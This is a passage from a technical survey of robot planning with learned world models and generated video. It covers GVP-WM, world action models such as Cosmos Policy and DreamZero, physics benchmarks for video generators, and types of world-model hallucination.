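GVP-WM clearly does better than following the same generated video directly, but its advantage over CEM is much less certain. With the released generator, it does worse than CEM in four of the five settings. With the adapted generator, it solves one to three more problems out of 50 than CEM in three settings, the same number in one, and eight more on the longer Wall problems.

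CEM may also be a weak baseline here. According to *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, the released version samples every action independently, although DINO-WM takes actions in blocks of five. Making one decision per block raised success in all nine settings tested.

GVP-WM planned faster than CEM, taking 86 seconds per episode on the shortest Push-T problems compared with 277. These times probably exclude video generation, since Ziakas and colleagues describe UniPi's planning time as negligible. Generating the video could add minutes with a generator of this size.

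UniPi's scores make the generated videos look worse than they are, because UniPi also failed on 48% of the shortest Push-T problems when given an expert video. In the VERA experiments, a separate UniPi-style baseline reached 74% on Push-T with generated videos and replanning, while VERA reached 93%. The set-ups differ, but translating videos into actions better clearly helps. Better evidence that the generated videos cannot be carried out comes from a version of GVP-WM that kept the states fixed to the video and optimised only the actions. Its success rate was 60% with expert videos, 12% with the adapted generator and 8% with the released one.

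GVP-WM already needs a separate DINO-WM model for each environment. To beat CEM with any consistency, it also needs a video generator adapted to the task, which further narrows the range of goals it can plan toward.

### Impossible events in the generated videos

Push-T and Wall look nothing like internet video, and the released generator often produced plans that broke the rules of both environments. Ziakas and colleagues show some of these plans after correction.

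| Event in the video | Outcome after correction, in the examples shown |
|---|---|
| The block changes shape or identity | One success, one failure |
| Large artefacts appear | One success, one failure |
| The agent passes through the block | Failure |
| The agent teleports to the goal | Failure |
| The agent is in two places at once | Successes and failures |

The project page for *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* also shows an object disintegrating but does not indicate whether the correction worked. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often correction succeeds for each kind of event.

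The different outcomes make some sense. If the block changes shape in one frame, the frames around it may still show the right route, and the optimiser can settle on a nearby state with a normal block. If the agent passes through the block, a small correction is not enough because the route is wrong, and following it in the simulator would push the block somewhere else. If the agent teleports, the plan leaves out the route. If the agent appears in two places, the plan may move toward either one.

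Ziakas and colleagues systematically tested only one fault, motion blur, which they imitated by averaging consecutive frames of expert videos. When they averaged ten frames, GVP-WM's success rate on the shortest Push-T problems fell from 98% to 82%, while UniPi's fell from 52% to almost zero. But blur is easier to correct than a teleport because it leaves objects in roughly the right place.

### Whether the video restrains model exploitation

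GVP-WM treats a plan as feasible if DINO-WM predicts it, but adversarial plans can exploit DINO-WM's errors. Tian and colleagues found such plans on Wall, though not on Push-T. Ziakas and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model can produce infeasible plans however good the video is.

Staying close to the video can help keep the planner from exploiting an error in the world model when doing so would change the predicted route. Suppose DINO-WM wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, and the video shows the agent using the door. A plan through the wall then has a higher video cost at every step where its predicted route differs from the one in the video.

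The video gives no such protection against an adversarial plan whose predicted route looks right but whose actions wouldn't produce it. Such a plan can match a sensible video perfectly. An impossible video could even make exploitation more likely, because the optimiser searches for actions that DINO-WM predicts will reproduce the impossible frames. If the video shows a jump, the actions predicted to come closest to it may be those whose effect DINO-WM overestimates. The limits on action size rule out only some of these actions.

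The ablations on the shortest Push-T problems separate the video's two uses, as a starting point and as a cost:

| Use of the video | Released generator | Adapted generator | Expert video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Cost only | 66% | 60% | 62% |
| Starting point only | 54% | 72% | 92% |
| Both | 56% | 82% | 98% |

The adapted generator scores 82% here and 80% in the main results. Penalising distance from the video did not help on its own, even with an expert video. Most of the expert video's benefit came from starting the search in the right place. The planner did worse with the released generator's videos than with no video.

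This suggests that the video mainly helps the optimiser find good plans, at least on Push-T. *Search or Scoring?* supports this reading. In 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM on Push-T, the model gave a known solution a lower cost than every candidate CEM had tried, so the planner would have chosen that solution if CEM had found it. GVP-WM's final selection among 500 variations is further evidence that DINO-WM's scoring is useful. The selection relies entirely on DINO-WM's predicted distance to the goal, which could favour plans that exploit the model's errors, but removing it lowered success from 82% to 72%.

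Short Push-T problems are therefore a poor test of whether a video keeps a planner from exploiting the model's errors, because there is little exploitation to prevent. Longer problems may differ. *Search or Scoring?* found that when the distance to the goal was doubled, half of DINO-WM's Push-T failures were cases where the model ranked a failing plan above the known solution. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks where the model's errors were larger, averaging 30 similar recorded action sequences without using the model solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the model to choose among the recordings solved at most 87. Staying close to recordings can thus avoid a model's errors, but those recordings contain actions that someone carried out, and a generated video contains no such actions.

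Ziakas and colleagues report success rates but not what DINO-WM predicted for the plans that failed. Comparing predicted and real outcomes on Wall, with and without the video cost, would show whether the video prevents exploitation or increases it. *Grounding Video Models to Actions Through Goal Conditioned Exploration* (Luo and Du, 2025) avoids the need for a second world model by letting the agent explore the environment directly, with the video's frames as goals. This requires extra interaction and training, which is much easier in a simulator than on a robot.

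### Video frames as goals for a real robot

*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) uses generated video more loosely, taking six frames from each video as successive goals. A small version of Wan2.1, fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations, generates the video from an instruction. CEM then plans toward each frame with JEPA-WM, looking only two steps ahead, and a policy fine-tuned on the same demonstrations provides the starting point for the search. The generated frames replace the intermediate images that people had to supply for V-JEPA 2-AC.

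On four pick-and-place tasks with a real arm, PILOT succeeded in 55 of 80 attempts. Without the policy's starting point, it succeeded in 44, and the policy alone succeeded in 11. Planning directly toward a photograph of the finished task never succeeded.

All the generated videos appeared to show the task being completed, so it would have been hard to predict the 25 failures by watching the videos. One known weakness is the fixed schedule, which V-JEPA 2-AC also had. The planner gets two attempts to reach each frame and then moves on. In simulation, replacing the generated frames with those from an expert's run raised success on the longest Push-T problems from 53% to 83%, with the same world model and search. Liu and colleagues suggest that the generated frames may be unreachable, badly timed or too inaccurate, or that the video may never show the task being finished, but they don't measure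 how much each fault contributes.

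## World action models, choosing among imagined futures

A planner that starts from a generated video needs a second model, or special software, to turn the video into actions, and the translation often fails. A world action model (WAM) produces the predicted frames and the actions together. It is usually a pretrained video generator that researchers have trained further on robot recordings. It differs from an action-conditioned world model in its inputs and outputs:

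world model: p(next observation | current observation, action)

WAM: p(future observations, actions | current observation, instruction)

A world action model (WAM) takes a goal and generates actions along with a predicted future. That future usually shows the actions succeeding, because the model learned mostly from successful demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify a WAM as a policy. It can run without search, but its output varies with the random noise it starts from, so a planner can also sample several pairs of actions and futures and pick the best.

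### Actions as frames of a video

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a WAM that works both ways. It starts from Cosmos-Predict2, a video generator with 2 billion parameters from the same family as the model that V-JEPA 2-AC outperformed. The generator compresses video into latent frames, which are blocks of numbers, and produces new ones by removing noise. The team kept the network's design and put the robot's data into extra latent frames. A robot with three cameras needs 11:

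| Latent frames | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Blank, needed for the video compression |
| 2 | Current position of the robot |
| 3–5 | Current camera images |
| 6 | The next block of actions |
| 7 | Position of the robot after those actions |
| 8–10 | Camera images after those actions |
| 11 | Value of the resulting state |

The predicted future is therefore a single moment at the end of the block, with no frames in between.

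A block of actions has far fewer numbers than a latent frame, so the team fills the frame with copies of the block. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, a block contains 32 actions of 7 numbers each, or 224 numbers. An image 224 pixels square would give a latent frame of 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers, enough for 56 copies. The team scales the actions to between −1 and 1 before copying them. It recovers actions from a generated frame by averaging the copies and reversing the scaling.

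The value estimates how well the attempt will end:

value = γ^(steps remaining) × final score

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and γ is slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a state 50 steps from complete success would have a value of 0.61, and one 100 steps away would have 0.37.

One network can act as the policy, the world model or the value function, depending on which frames it receives without noise:

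| Frames given | Frames generated | Role | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Actions, future state, value | Policy | 50% |
| Current state, actions | Future state, value | World model | 25% |
| Current state, actions, future state | Value | Value function | 25% |

Without any search, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 67.1% of RoboCasa trials. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it scored 93.6 out of 100, compared with 88.6 for the policy π0.5. When the objects or their positions were unfamiliar, π0.5 did slightly better, scoring 92.5 to Cosmos Policy's 89.3. The team trained one model on 185 demonstrations of the four tasks, which included folding a shirt and putting candy in a ziploc bag. An instruction could name which object to put on a plate, but the robot tests included no new kinds of task.

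### Choosing among eight proposals

The policy proposes eight blocks of actions. For each block, the world model predicts the future state three times, and the value function scores each predicted state five times, giving 15 values. The planner checks whether most of the 15 indicate success or failure and averages only the values in the majority. If nine values are 0.9 and six are 0.1, the result is 0.9, whereas averaging all 15 would give 0.58. The robot carries out the whole block with the highest result before planning again.

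The majority rule keeps a few overoptimistic predictions from deciding the choice. It can't remove an error that most of the predictions share, and some errors are likely to be shared because all 15 predictions come from the same network.

The team found that demonstrations alone were not enough for planning, because nearly all show success. For example, the original model could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the bag's slider. The team fine-tuned a copy on 648 recorded attempts by several policies, including failures. The original model still proposes the actions, and the fine-tuned copy predicts and scores the results.

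Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on the two hardest tasks from difficult starting positions. It also beat a version that scored the actions directly without predicting a future state, so the predicted images probably helped. But 505 of the 648 attempts came from the team's earlier tests on the same robot tasks, and the fine-tuned copy may have seen similar starting positions. Planning also took 4.9 seconds on eight graphics cards for every 2 seconds of movement, compared with 0.95 seconds on one card without it.

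### New tasks given in words

DreamZero, a WAM that Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters, handles a much wider range of goals. It receives recent camera images, the robot's position and an instruction, and removes noise from the future video and the actions at the same time. Ye and colleagues write its task as a product:

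p(video, actions) = p(video) × p(actions | video)

Both factors also depend on the recent images and the robot's position, and the video depends on the instruction. UniPi uses the same division, but here one network does both parts. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in one predicted video don't carry over into the next.

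Ye and colleagues trained one version on about 500 hours of varied work by a two-armed AgiBot robot and another on Droid, the Franka dataset also used for V-JEPA 2-AC. They then instructed both robots to do tasks absent from the training data, such as untying shoelaces, ironing and painting. The comparison policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, start from VLMs and output actions without predicting video.

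| Robot and measure | DreamZero | Best comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 new tasks, average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks, average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks, full success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

On the Franka arm, DreamZero fully succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts and GR00T in 5 of 40, a small difference. DreamZero's lead is clearer in the progress scores, which give partial credit. DreamZero did best at removing a hat from a mannequin, with 86% progress. The comparison policies often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some of their partial credit.

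Training DreamZero on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no recorded actions, raised its progress on those tasks from 38% to 54%. The margins of error are wide, but if the gain is real, a small amount of such video would extend the range of goals.

DreamZero generates one future and follows it without comparing alternatives, so no search can select a future because of its errors. Ye and colleagues still found that most failures came from mistakes in the generated video, which the robot then carried out faithfully. A version with 5 billion parameters produced more visual hallucinations, and its progress on easy pick-and-place tasks was 21%, compared with 50% for the larger model.

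### Acting without generating the future

Generating video at every step is slow, and the benefit of a WAM might come mainly from learning to predict during training. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model on both future video and actions while preventing the action part from seeing the future frames. On the robot, the model generates no future frames. The video network processes the current image once, and a smaller network produces the actions from the video network's internal features. This takes 190 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time needed by existing WAMs that generate futures.

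They compared four versions on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-armed tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no future generated | 91.8% |
| Future and actions generated together | 90.6% |
| Future generated first, then actions | 91.3% |
| Fast-WAM trained without video prediction | 83.8% |

Generating the future made almost no difference, but learning to predict it added 8 points. Other results agree with both parts of this finding. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* reports that a released Fast-WAM model succeeded in 96.4% of 2,000 episodes on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated arm tasks. The Cosmos Policy team removed training targets one after another in RoboCasa, and by far the largest drop, from 62.5% to 44.4%, came when the policy no longer had to predict the future state.

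Yuan, Dong and colleagues trained on demonstrations of the same RoboTwin tasks they tested on. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on less familiar tasks, using the same video generator and an action network of the same size. The LIBERO-PRO tests change the objects, their positions or the instructions. For the last two rows, the models were trained on Droid.

| Test | Fast-WAM | Future generated first |
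|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| Three unseen tasks in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Three unseen tasks on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The gap on the unseen tasks is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 trials per task. Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction. In a task that required putting three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. The video generator could still predict sensible futures in these scenes, so the action network failed to use what the generator had learned.

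Kapoor and colleagues also found that the robot doesn't need the finished frames. In their type of generator, each pattern of starting noise leads to one future. During training, their model, iWAM, works backwards from the real future to the noise that would produce it, runs the video network once on that noise, and gives the resulting features to the action network. On the robot, it draws random noise and again runs the video network once. This commits the actions to one possible future without generating its frames. In simulation, iWAM came close to the success rate of full generation with about one-sixth of the delay.

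Two other systems keep a reduced form of prediction for similar reasons. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) predicts a short sequence of latent actions to guide the robot, and *GlanceWAM* (2026) generates occasional future frames in the background while the robot moves.

A result in *One from Infinity* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. Their system freezes a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trains only a 60-million-parameter network to predict future representations and actions. The actions depend on features of the current scene, as in Fast-WAM. Yet on LIBERO-Plus, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, it scored 63.1%, against Fast-WAM's 50.0%. Du, Xie and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a large model can erase some of the robustness it gained in pretraining. Part of Fast-WAM's weakness on unfamiliar tasks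 may therefore come from how it was fine-tuned, though the two systems differ in too many ways to tell how much.

### How much a better choice could gain

These comparisons involve a single future per decision. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied choosing among several futures, using the released Cosmos Policy model in RoboCasa. They distinguished between how much a perfect choice among the model's proposals would gain and how much of that gain a planner gets by scoring the predicted futures.

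The researchers saved the simulator's state at 48 decisions from the early part of four tasks. At each decision, the model proposed 16 blocks of actions, each with a predicted future. For each of the 768 proposals, the researchers restored the saved state, executed the proposal's first 16 actions, let the same policy finish the task and recorded whether it succeeded. A perfect chooser succeeds at a decision if at least one of the 16 proposals leads to success.

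In a second experiment, they took 64 decisions from all phases of the tasks and executed all 32 actions, so that the predicted image showed the moment the block ended.

| Way of choosing among 16 proposals | 48 early decisions | 64 decisions, full blocks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Cosmos Policy's own value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity of the predicted image to the current one | 68.8% | 50.0% |
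| A VLM's judgement of progress | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Perfect choice, from the real outcomes | 79.2% | 59.4% |

A perfect choice would add 9 or 10 points, but choosing by the scores achieved almost none of that gain. The best result came from the learned value in the second experiment, which achieved 15% of the possible gain. Resampling the episodes gave a range for this result from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 5.8.

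The choice mattered at few decisions. At 42 of the 48, either all 16 proposals led to success or all led to failure. The possible gain comes entirely from the other six:

gain = (mixed decisions / all decisions) × average share of failing proposals at mixed decisions

At the six mixed decisions, an average of 82.3% of the proposals failed, so the gain is 6/48 × 82.3%, or 10.3 points. The learned value and the VLM never ranked a successful proposal first at these decisions, and image similarity did so once. Random choice would be right about once in six, so these results don't show that the scores are worse than chance. All six decisions also came from just three runs.

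Yuan, Yuan and colleagues then let the planner choose among four proposals throughout full runs of 24 tasks. The success rate was 66.8% when it chose by the learned value and 65.9% when it had only a single proposal, a difference well within the uncertainty. Choosing by sharpness, smooth motion or general image quality did no better. Two of the VLM scores rated all four proposals the same in 60% and 79% of decisions, respectively.

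The experiments don't establish whether the predicted images don't show the difference between success and failure or the scorers fail to detect it. The researchers would have needed to compare predicted and real images for the same actions to find out, but they had not saved the real ones. They conclude that WAMs should be judged both on how their predictions look and on whether those predictions help in choosing actions.

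This result is consistent with the 12.5-point gain on the real robot, because Yuan, Yuan and colleagues used the model as released, without the extra training on failed attempts that the Cosmos Policy team considered critical for planning. Together, the two studies suggest that a WAM trained mostly on successes evaluates its own proposals poorly. Running the same test on the fine-tuned planning model would show how much of the possible gain the extra training recovers.

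### Staying close to familiar actions

CEM can select actions far from the training data, where the model's errors are often largest. A WAM's planner instead chooses among actions that are likely under the trained policy.

Suppose the world model wrongly predicts success for some strange movement, and the policy produces that movement once in 10,000 samples. The chance that eight proposals include it is 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.08%. CEM could find the same movement by sampling closer to high-scoring actions over many rounds. Restricting the search to policy proposals therefore works like the penalties and action limits of earlier planners, without adding a term to the cost function.

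The same calculation applies to a useful movement. If a new goal requires a movement that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples, that movement will almost never be among the planner's candidates, however accurate the world model is. This is a serious limit for test-time goals, because the policy may produce eight versions of a familiar grasp for an unfamiliar instruction, none of which is the right action.

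Cosmos Policy's proposals for any one decision are very similar. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues found that the spread of actions at a single decision was only 1.6% of the spread across all decisions. For two other WAMs, LingBot-VA and RynnVLA, the figures were 4.9% and 9.3%, though on different benchmarks. Repeating whole runs with 16 different random seeds helped on some tasks but not others. The share of scenes with at least one success rose from 20% to 63% for setting up a coffee mug, but stayed at 63% for moving an object from the counter to a cabinet.

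Greater variety alone may not help. When the researchers picked the most widely separated proposals from a pool of 32, a perfect choice among them succeeded no more often than a perfect choice among the first few. Useful alternatives have to differ in their outcomes, and the distance between motor commands doesn't measure that. PILOT, the planner that follows generated frames, compromises by starting CEM from a policy's proposal and then letting the search move away from it.

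Planning can also go wrong with familiar actions. Pulling a bag's slider is common in the training data, but a world model trained on few examples of the slider slipping may predict success for a weak grip. *Cosmos Policy* does not report how often the chosen actions were predicted to succeed but failed on the robot, so the protection against exploitation is plausible but unmeasured.

### Checking that frames and actions agree

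Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, look for errors by splitting a prediction into two parts that are easier to check:

p(next state | current state, action) ∝ p(next state | current state) × p(action | current state, next state)

The first factor measures whether the next state is plausible, which a model can learn from ordinary video without recorded actions. The second measures whether the given action would lead to that state. An inverse-dynamics model can estimate this from only a few relevant features, such as the positions of the gripper and the object it touches.

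World Action Verifier starts with several plausible future states proposed by a generator trained on video. The inverse-dynamics model infers an action for each state, and the world model predicts where that action leads. A large difference between the proposed and predicted states suggests an error. The round-trip check for DINO-WM and LeWM starts instead from the predicted result of a planned action. World Action Verifier avoids this because a weak world model may predict a state so odd that the inverse-dynamics model fails on it too.

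In an invented example, the generator proposes two futures for a cup that stands at 0:

| Proposed position | Inferred push | World model's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 3 cm | 3.2 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 6 cm | 6 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |

Liu, Feng and colleagues use the check to decide which data to collect. The robot performs the push with the largest difference, here the second one, which a cautious planner would avoid. Both the world model and the inverse-dynamics model then train on the result. This directs practice toward actions that demonstrations rarely cover. A policy mainly has to produce good actions, but a world model used for planning must also predict the outcomes of bad ones correctly so that the planner can reject them.

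In a simple grid world, the inverse-dynamics model stayed accurate as Liu, Feng and colleagues added objects, while the world model quickly got worse. Across nine simulated tasks, the method needed about half as much data as other ways of choosing what to collect, and policies trained with the improved world models did about 22% better. They did not test the method as a filter on plans.

Such a filter would miss some important failures. If the world model and the inverse-dynamics model learned the same mistake from the same robot data, they would agree on a wrong prediction. The filter also checks only whether the actions match the frames, and in DreamZero they usually do. If DreamZero's video shows the gripper closing beside a cup and the actions reproduce that movement exactly, the plan passes even though the robot will miss the cup.

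## Whether realistic video leads to good decisions

A generated video can look real, and even match the robot's actions frame by frame, while showing a grasp that would fail in reality. Most benchmarks for video models score the video's appearance or physics, but planning requires predicted outcomes that rank better actions above worse ones. Several groups measured this directly in 2026.

### Impossible events that persist

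Physics benchmarks show that current video generators still get a lot wrong. *K2V* (2026) lists the strongest recent image-to-video entries on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark of physical understanding, which in November 2026 included FLUX 3 (51.1), Odyssey 3 Pro (50.0), and Cosmos3-Super combined with the Physis-Lang method (48.2). FLUX 3 and Odyssey 3 Pro each reached 54.7 when they generated eight videos per scene and one was kept. The K2V method scored 55.0 with a single video per scene. It sets the state of the scene at chosen moments and uses Wan2.2 to generate the motion between them. On the benchmark, visual quality and physical understanding were largely uncorrelated across current generators.

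Video models remain particularly weak at contact between objects. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects but 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. *PVBench* (2026) tested six newer and older generators, and all of them, including the top-ranked Seedance 2.5, scored low on collisions, forces and energy changes. Pushing and grasping depend on these. Relatively few papers on world models focus on physics, which is a main contribution of 17% of the 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared with 62.5% for controllability.

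In generated robot scenes, even the objects are unstable. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five generators on scenes with two robots, the humanoid GR1 and the two-armed AgiBot, and used an object detector to compare each generated video with a real recording of the same task. A phantom event is an object appearing or vanishing only in the generated video, and a position error is an object drifting from its real path or jumping.

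| Model | Phantom events per 100 frames, GR1 | Phantom events, AgiBot | Position errors per 100 frames, GR1 | Position errors, AgiBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict2 | 10.8 | 34.1 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 17.1 | 27.4 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 20.7 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 14.5 |
| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 21.0 | 32.2 | 4.9 | 12.8 |

The detector can miss an object, so the exact rates are uncertain. The ranking also depends on the robot, since Cosmos Predict2 had the fewest phantom events on GR1 and the most on AgiBot. Khose and colleagues trained policies from both Cosmos models and found success rates of 95% for Predict2 and 87% for Predict2.5 on the simulated LIBERO tasks. These results match the ranking on GR1 but not on AgiBot, so they are weak evidence that phantom events harm policies.

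Comparing whole frames can hide such errors. In *RigidBench* (2026), two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the true paths of moving objects most closely, but their frames were the least similar to the real ones. Someone choosing a world model by frame similarity would have rejected the models with the most accurate motion.

Vision-language models (VLMs) don't reliably catch the errors either. The best one tested in *Principia* (2026) distinguished physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones 67% of the time, and most scored near the 50% expected from guessing. This matters for planners that use a VLM to score predicted videos, as Video Language Planning does.

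### Video models inside an acting agent

A physics score doesn't show whether a video model helps an agent act. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., ICLR 2026) tests this by connecting a range of image and video generators to simulated agents. At each step, the agent proposes a few plans, the generator predicts what the camera would see under each one, and a VLM usually picks the best. The agent carries out some or all of that plan and repeats the process. A shared interface translates the plans into the input each generator needs, such as a sentence, a camera path or a list of commands.

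| Task | What the agent must do | Episodes | Plans compared per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Move around to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an extreme angle | 551 | 2 |
| Navigation | Reach the place where a goal photograph was taken | 144 | 3 |
| Question answering | Explore a building and answer a question about it | 184 | 3 |
| Manipulation | Push buttons, slide a block, insert a peg or stack cups with a robot arm | 200 | 5 |

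The generators included Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), with 1.5 billion parameters, and several versions of Wan, with up to 14 billion. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested them as released and after further training on about 40,000 clips labelled with actions. This training took only 29 GPU-hours for SVD and 74 for Wan2.1. The navigation clips came from buildings that don't appear in the tests.

In the table below, a VLM proposes and selects the plans. Question answering is scored out of 100, and the other columns show success rates.

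| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Question answering | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 | 44.5% |
| SVD, released | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 | 44.0% |
| SVD, further trained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1, released | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, further trained | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 | Not tested |
| Wan2.2 (14B), released | 59.5% | 43.1% | 47.2 | Not tested |
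| Wan2.2 (14B), further trained | 62.4% | 46.5% | 48.4 | Not tested |
| Runway Gen4, released | 64.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A world model clearly helped with recognition, but the other gains are smaller or less certain. Further training of Wan2.1 raised the navigation success rate by seven percentage points, or ten more successes in 144 episodes.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rated the videos for aesthetics and image quality and found that high ratings did not ensure success at recognition. Success was more clearly related to controllability, which they measured as the similarity between the predicted views and the real views after the same actions. This measure also depends on how accurately a model predicts in general, so it doesn't isolate how well the model follows its action input.

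### Models that ignore their action input

Some of the generators in these tests failed to follow even simple actions. When every action in a plan was "forward", the camera in some videos drifted elsewhere or the scene changed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to training on web video. In an unfamiliar setting, a generator may produce the kind of motion common in that video instead of the commanded motion.

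Suppose an agent compares "turn left" with "go forward", and the generator shows the camera moving forward in both cases. The videos could be sharp and physically possible, but they would give the planner no reason to prefer either action. If random details made one video look closer to the goal, the planner would choose based on noise.

Further training on recorded actions made the predictions follow the commands better. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding this data helps more than upgrading the generator. Increasing the number of clips from 400 to 80,000 raised Wan2.1's recognition success from 60.3% to 63.3%. With 40,000 clips, Wan2.1 did about as well as Wan2.2, which was trained on far more web video.

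The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Runway Gen4 had the highest recognition score without further training, so a strong generator can sometimes make up for the missing action data. The 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 gained less than one point on recognition and nothing on navigation from the extra training.

Manipulation was harder for the video models than moving a camera. When a VLM proposed the plans, the best gain was two percentage points, or four more successes in 200 episodes. When a diffusion policy proposed them, SVD raised success on three of the tasks from 24.0% to 44.7%. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had removed the text input from this policy to make its proposals more varied. The policy therefore had no information about which coloured target the instruction named, so part of the gain probably came from the VLM choosing a proposal that fitted the instruction.

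Decisions based on the same predictions also improved with a different scoring method. For navigation, replacing the VLM with a simple measure of similarity to the goal photograph raised success from 43.1% to 47.9% with SVD and from 45.1% to 48.6% with Wan2.1.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Outsiders rarely have access to all of a large generator's training data, so it is hard for them to trace its errors to gaps in that data. For *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) therefore built their own dataset, MMBench2. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. It records every action and reward, and researchers can run each task's simulator to see what would have happened. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model, based on Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks and kept the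 other 10 for testing.

They distinguish three kinds of hallucination by where the error arises.

**Perceptual hallucination** occurs when the model encodes the current image wrongly, before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A planner would then look for a route through the wrong maze.

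**Action-marginalized hallucination** occurs when the prediction barely depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among different clips and measure how much the prediction error grows:

action-shuffle ratio = error with shuffled actions / error with the correct actions

They count the model as ignoring the action if the ratio is below 1.1. On the unseen tasks, the original model's ratio was 1.12, barely above this threshold.

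**Scene-diverging hallucination** occurs when a longer rollout includes an impossible event. In Pong, for example, the ball should leave play after a point, but the model may teleport it back. If the goal is to keep the ball in play, a planner using this model could choose actions that miss the ball.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three follow from gaps in the training data, which contain too few scenes like the current one, too few different actions in that kind of scene, or too few examples of the states that the rollout reaches. The table that turned into a sink in UniSim would fit this explanation, since UniSim's training data presumably contained few examples of hand-washing in tabletop robot scenes.

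Each task had 260 episodes, but an episode could last anywhere from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the original training mix, which sampled frames evenly, gave the longest tasks 40 times as much weight as the shortest. When Hansen and Wang sampled tasks evenly instead, predictions on new recordings of the 200 training tasks became more accurate and more sensitive to actions. The change did not improve the images for the 10 unseen tasks, because reweighting can't add scenes that are missing from the data.

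They also tested three warning signals that need no labels:

- how much a predicted state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the final denoising steps
- how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise

Each signal's correlation with rollout error had a magnitude of about 0.8. The signals detected diverged scenes with AUROC scores of 0.92 to 0.94, about the same as the 0.93 obtained from the amount of motion in the scene alone. The tests also used recorded action sequences. The signals might fail if a planner searched for plans that keep them low, as scores based on predicted states failed in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

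### Adapting to a new environment with 50 trajectories

Hansen and Wang also use a warning signal to decide which data to collect. Their planner looks for actions whose predicted result changes most when the model decodes and re-encodes it. The agent then performs those actions and the model trains on the results, so searching for the model's errors also helps correct them, much as in World Action Verifier.

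For each unseen task, they collected 50 trajectories in this way and fine-tuned the model on them. The trajectories are "real" in that they come from the task's simulator instead of the world model, and no physical robot was involved. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the actions. Video accuracy is relative to repeating the last frame, so a negative number means the model did worse than that. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from planning with CEM.

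| Data for fine-tuning | Video accuracy (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

For comparison, random actions scored 0.118. The warning signal's data raised the score from 0.276 to 0.325, a little over half the improvement that expert or human data gave.

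Fine-tuning on random actions made the predicted video far more accurate but lowered the task score from 0.276 to 0.228. This may be because the planner starts its search from actions suggested by an imitation policy, and that policy learned to imitate random behaviour. The result comes from only three episodes per task, but it shows how much more accurate video can fail to improve decisions.

Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots, whose sensors are noisy and give only a partial view. Perceptual hallucination may be less common in larger video models. Wan2.1's image compressor, which was trained on far more varied video, reconstructed images from the unseen tasks almost perfectly without fine-tuning, while Hansen and Wang's own compressor failed badly. But more video does not remove every kind of gap, since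 large pretrained generators also ignored actions in World-In-World.

### Regret and support

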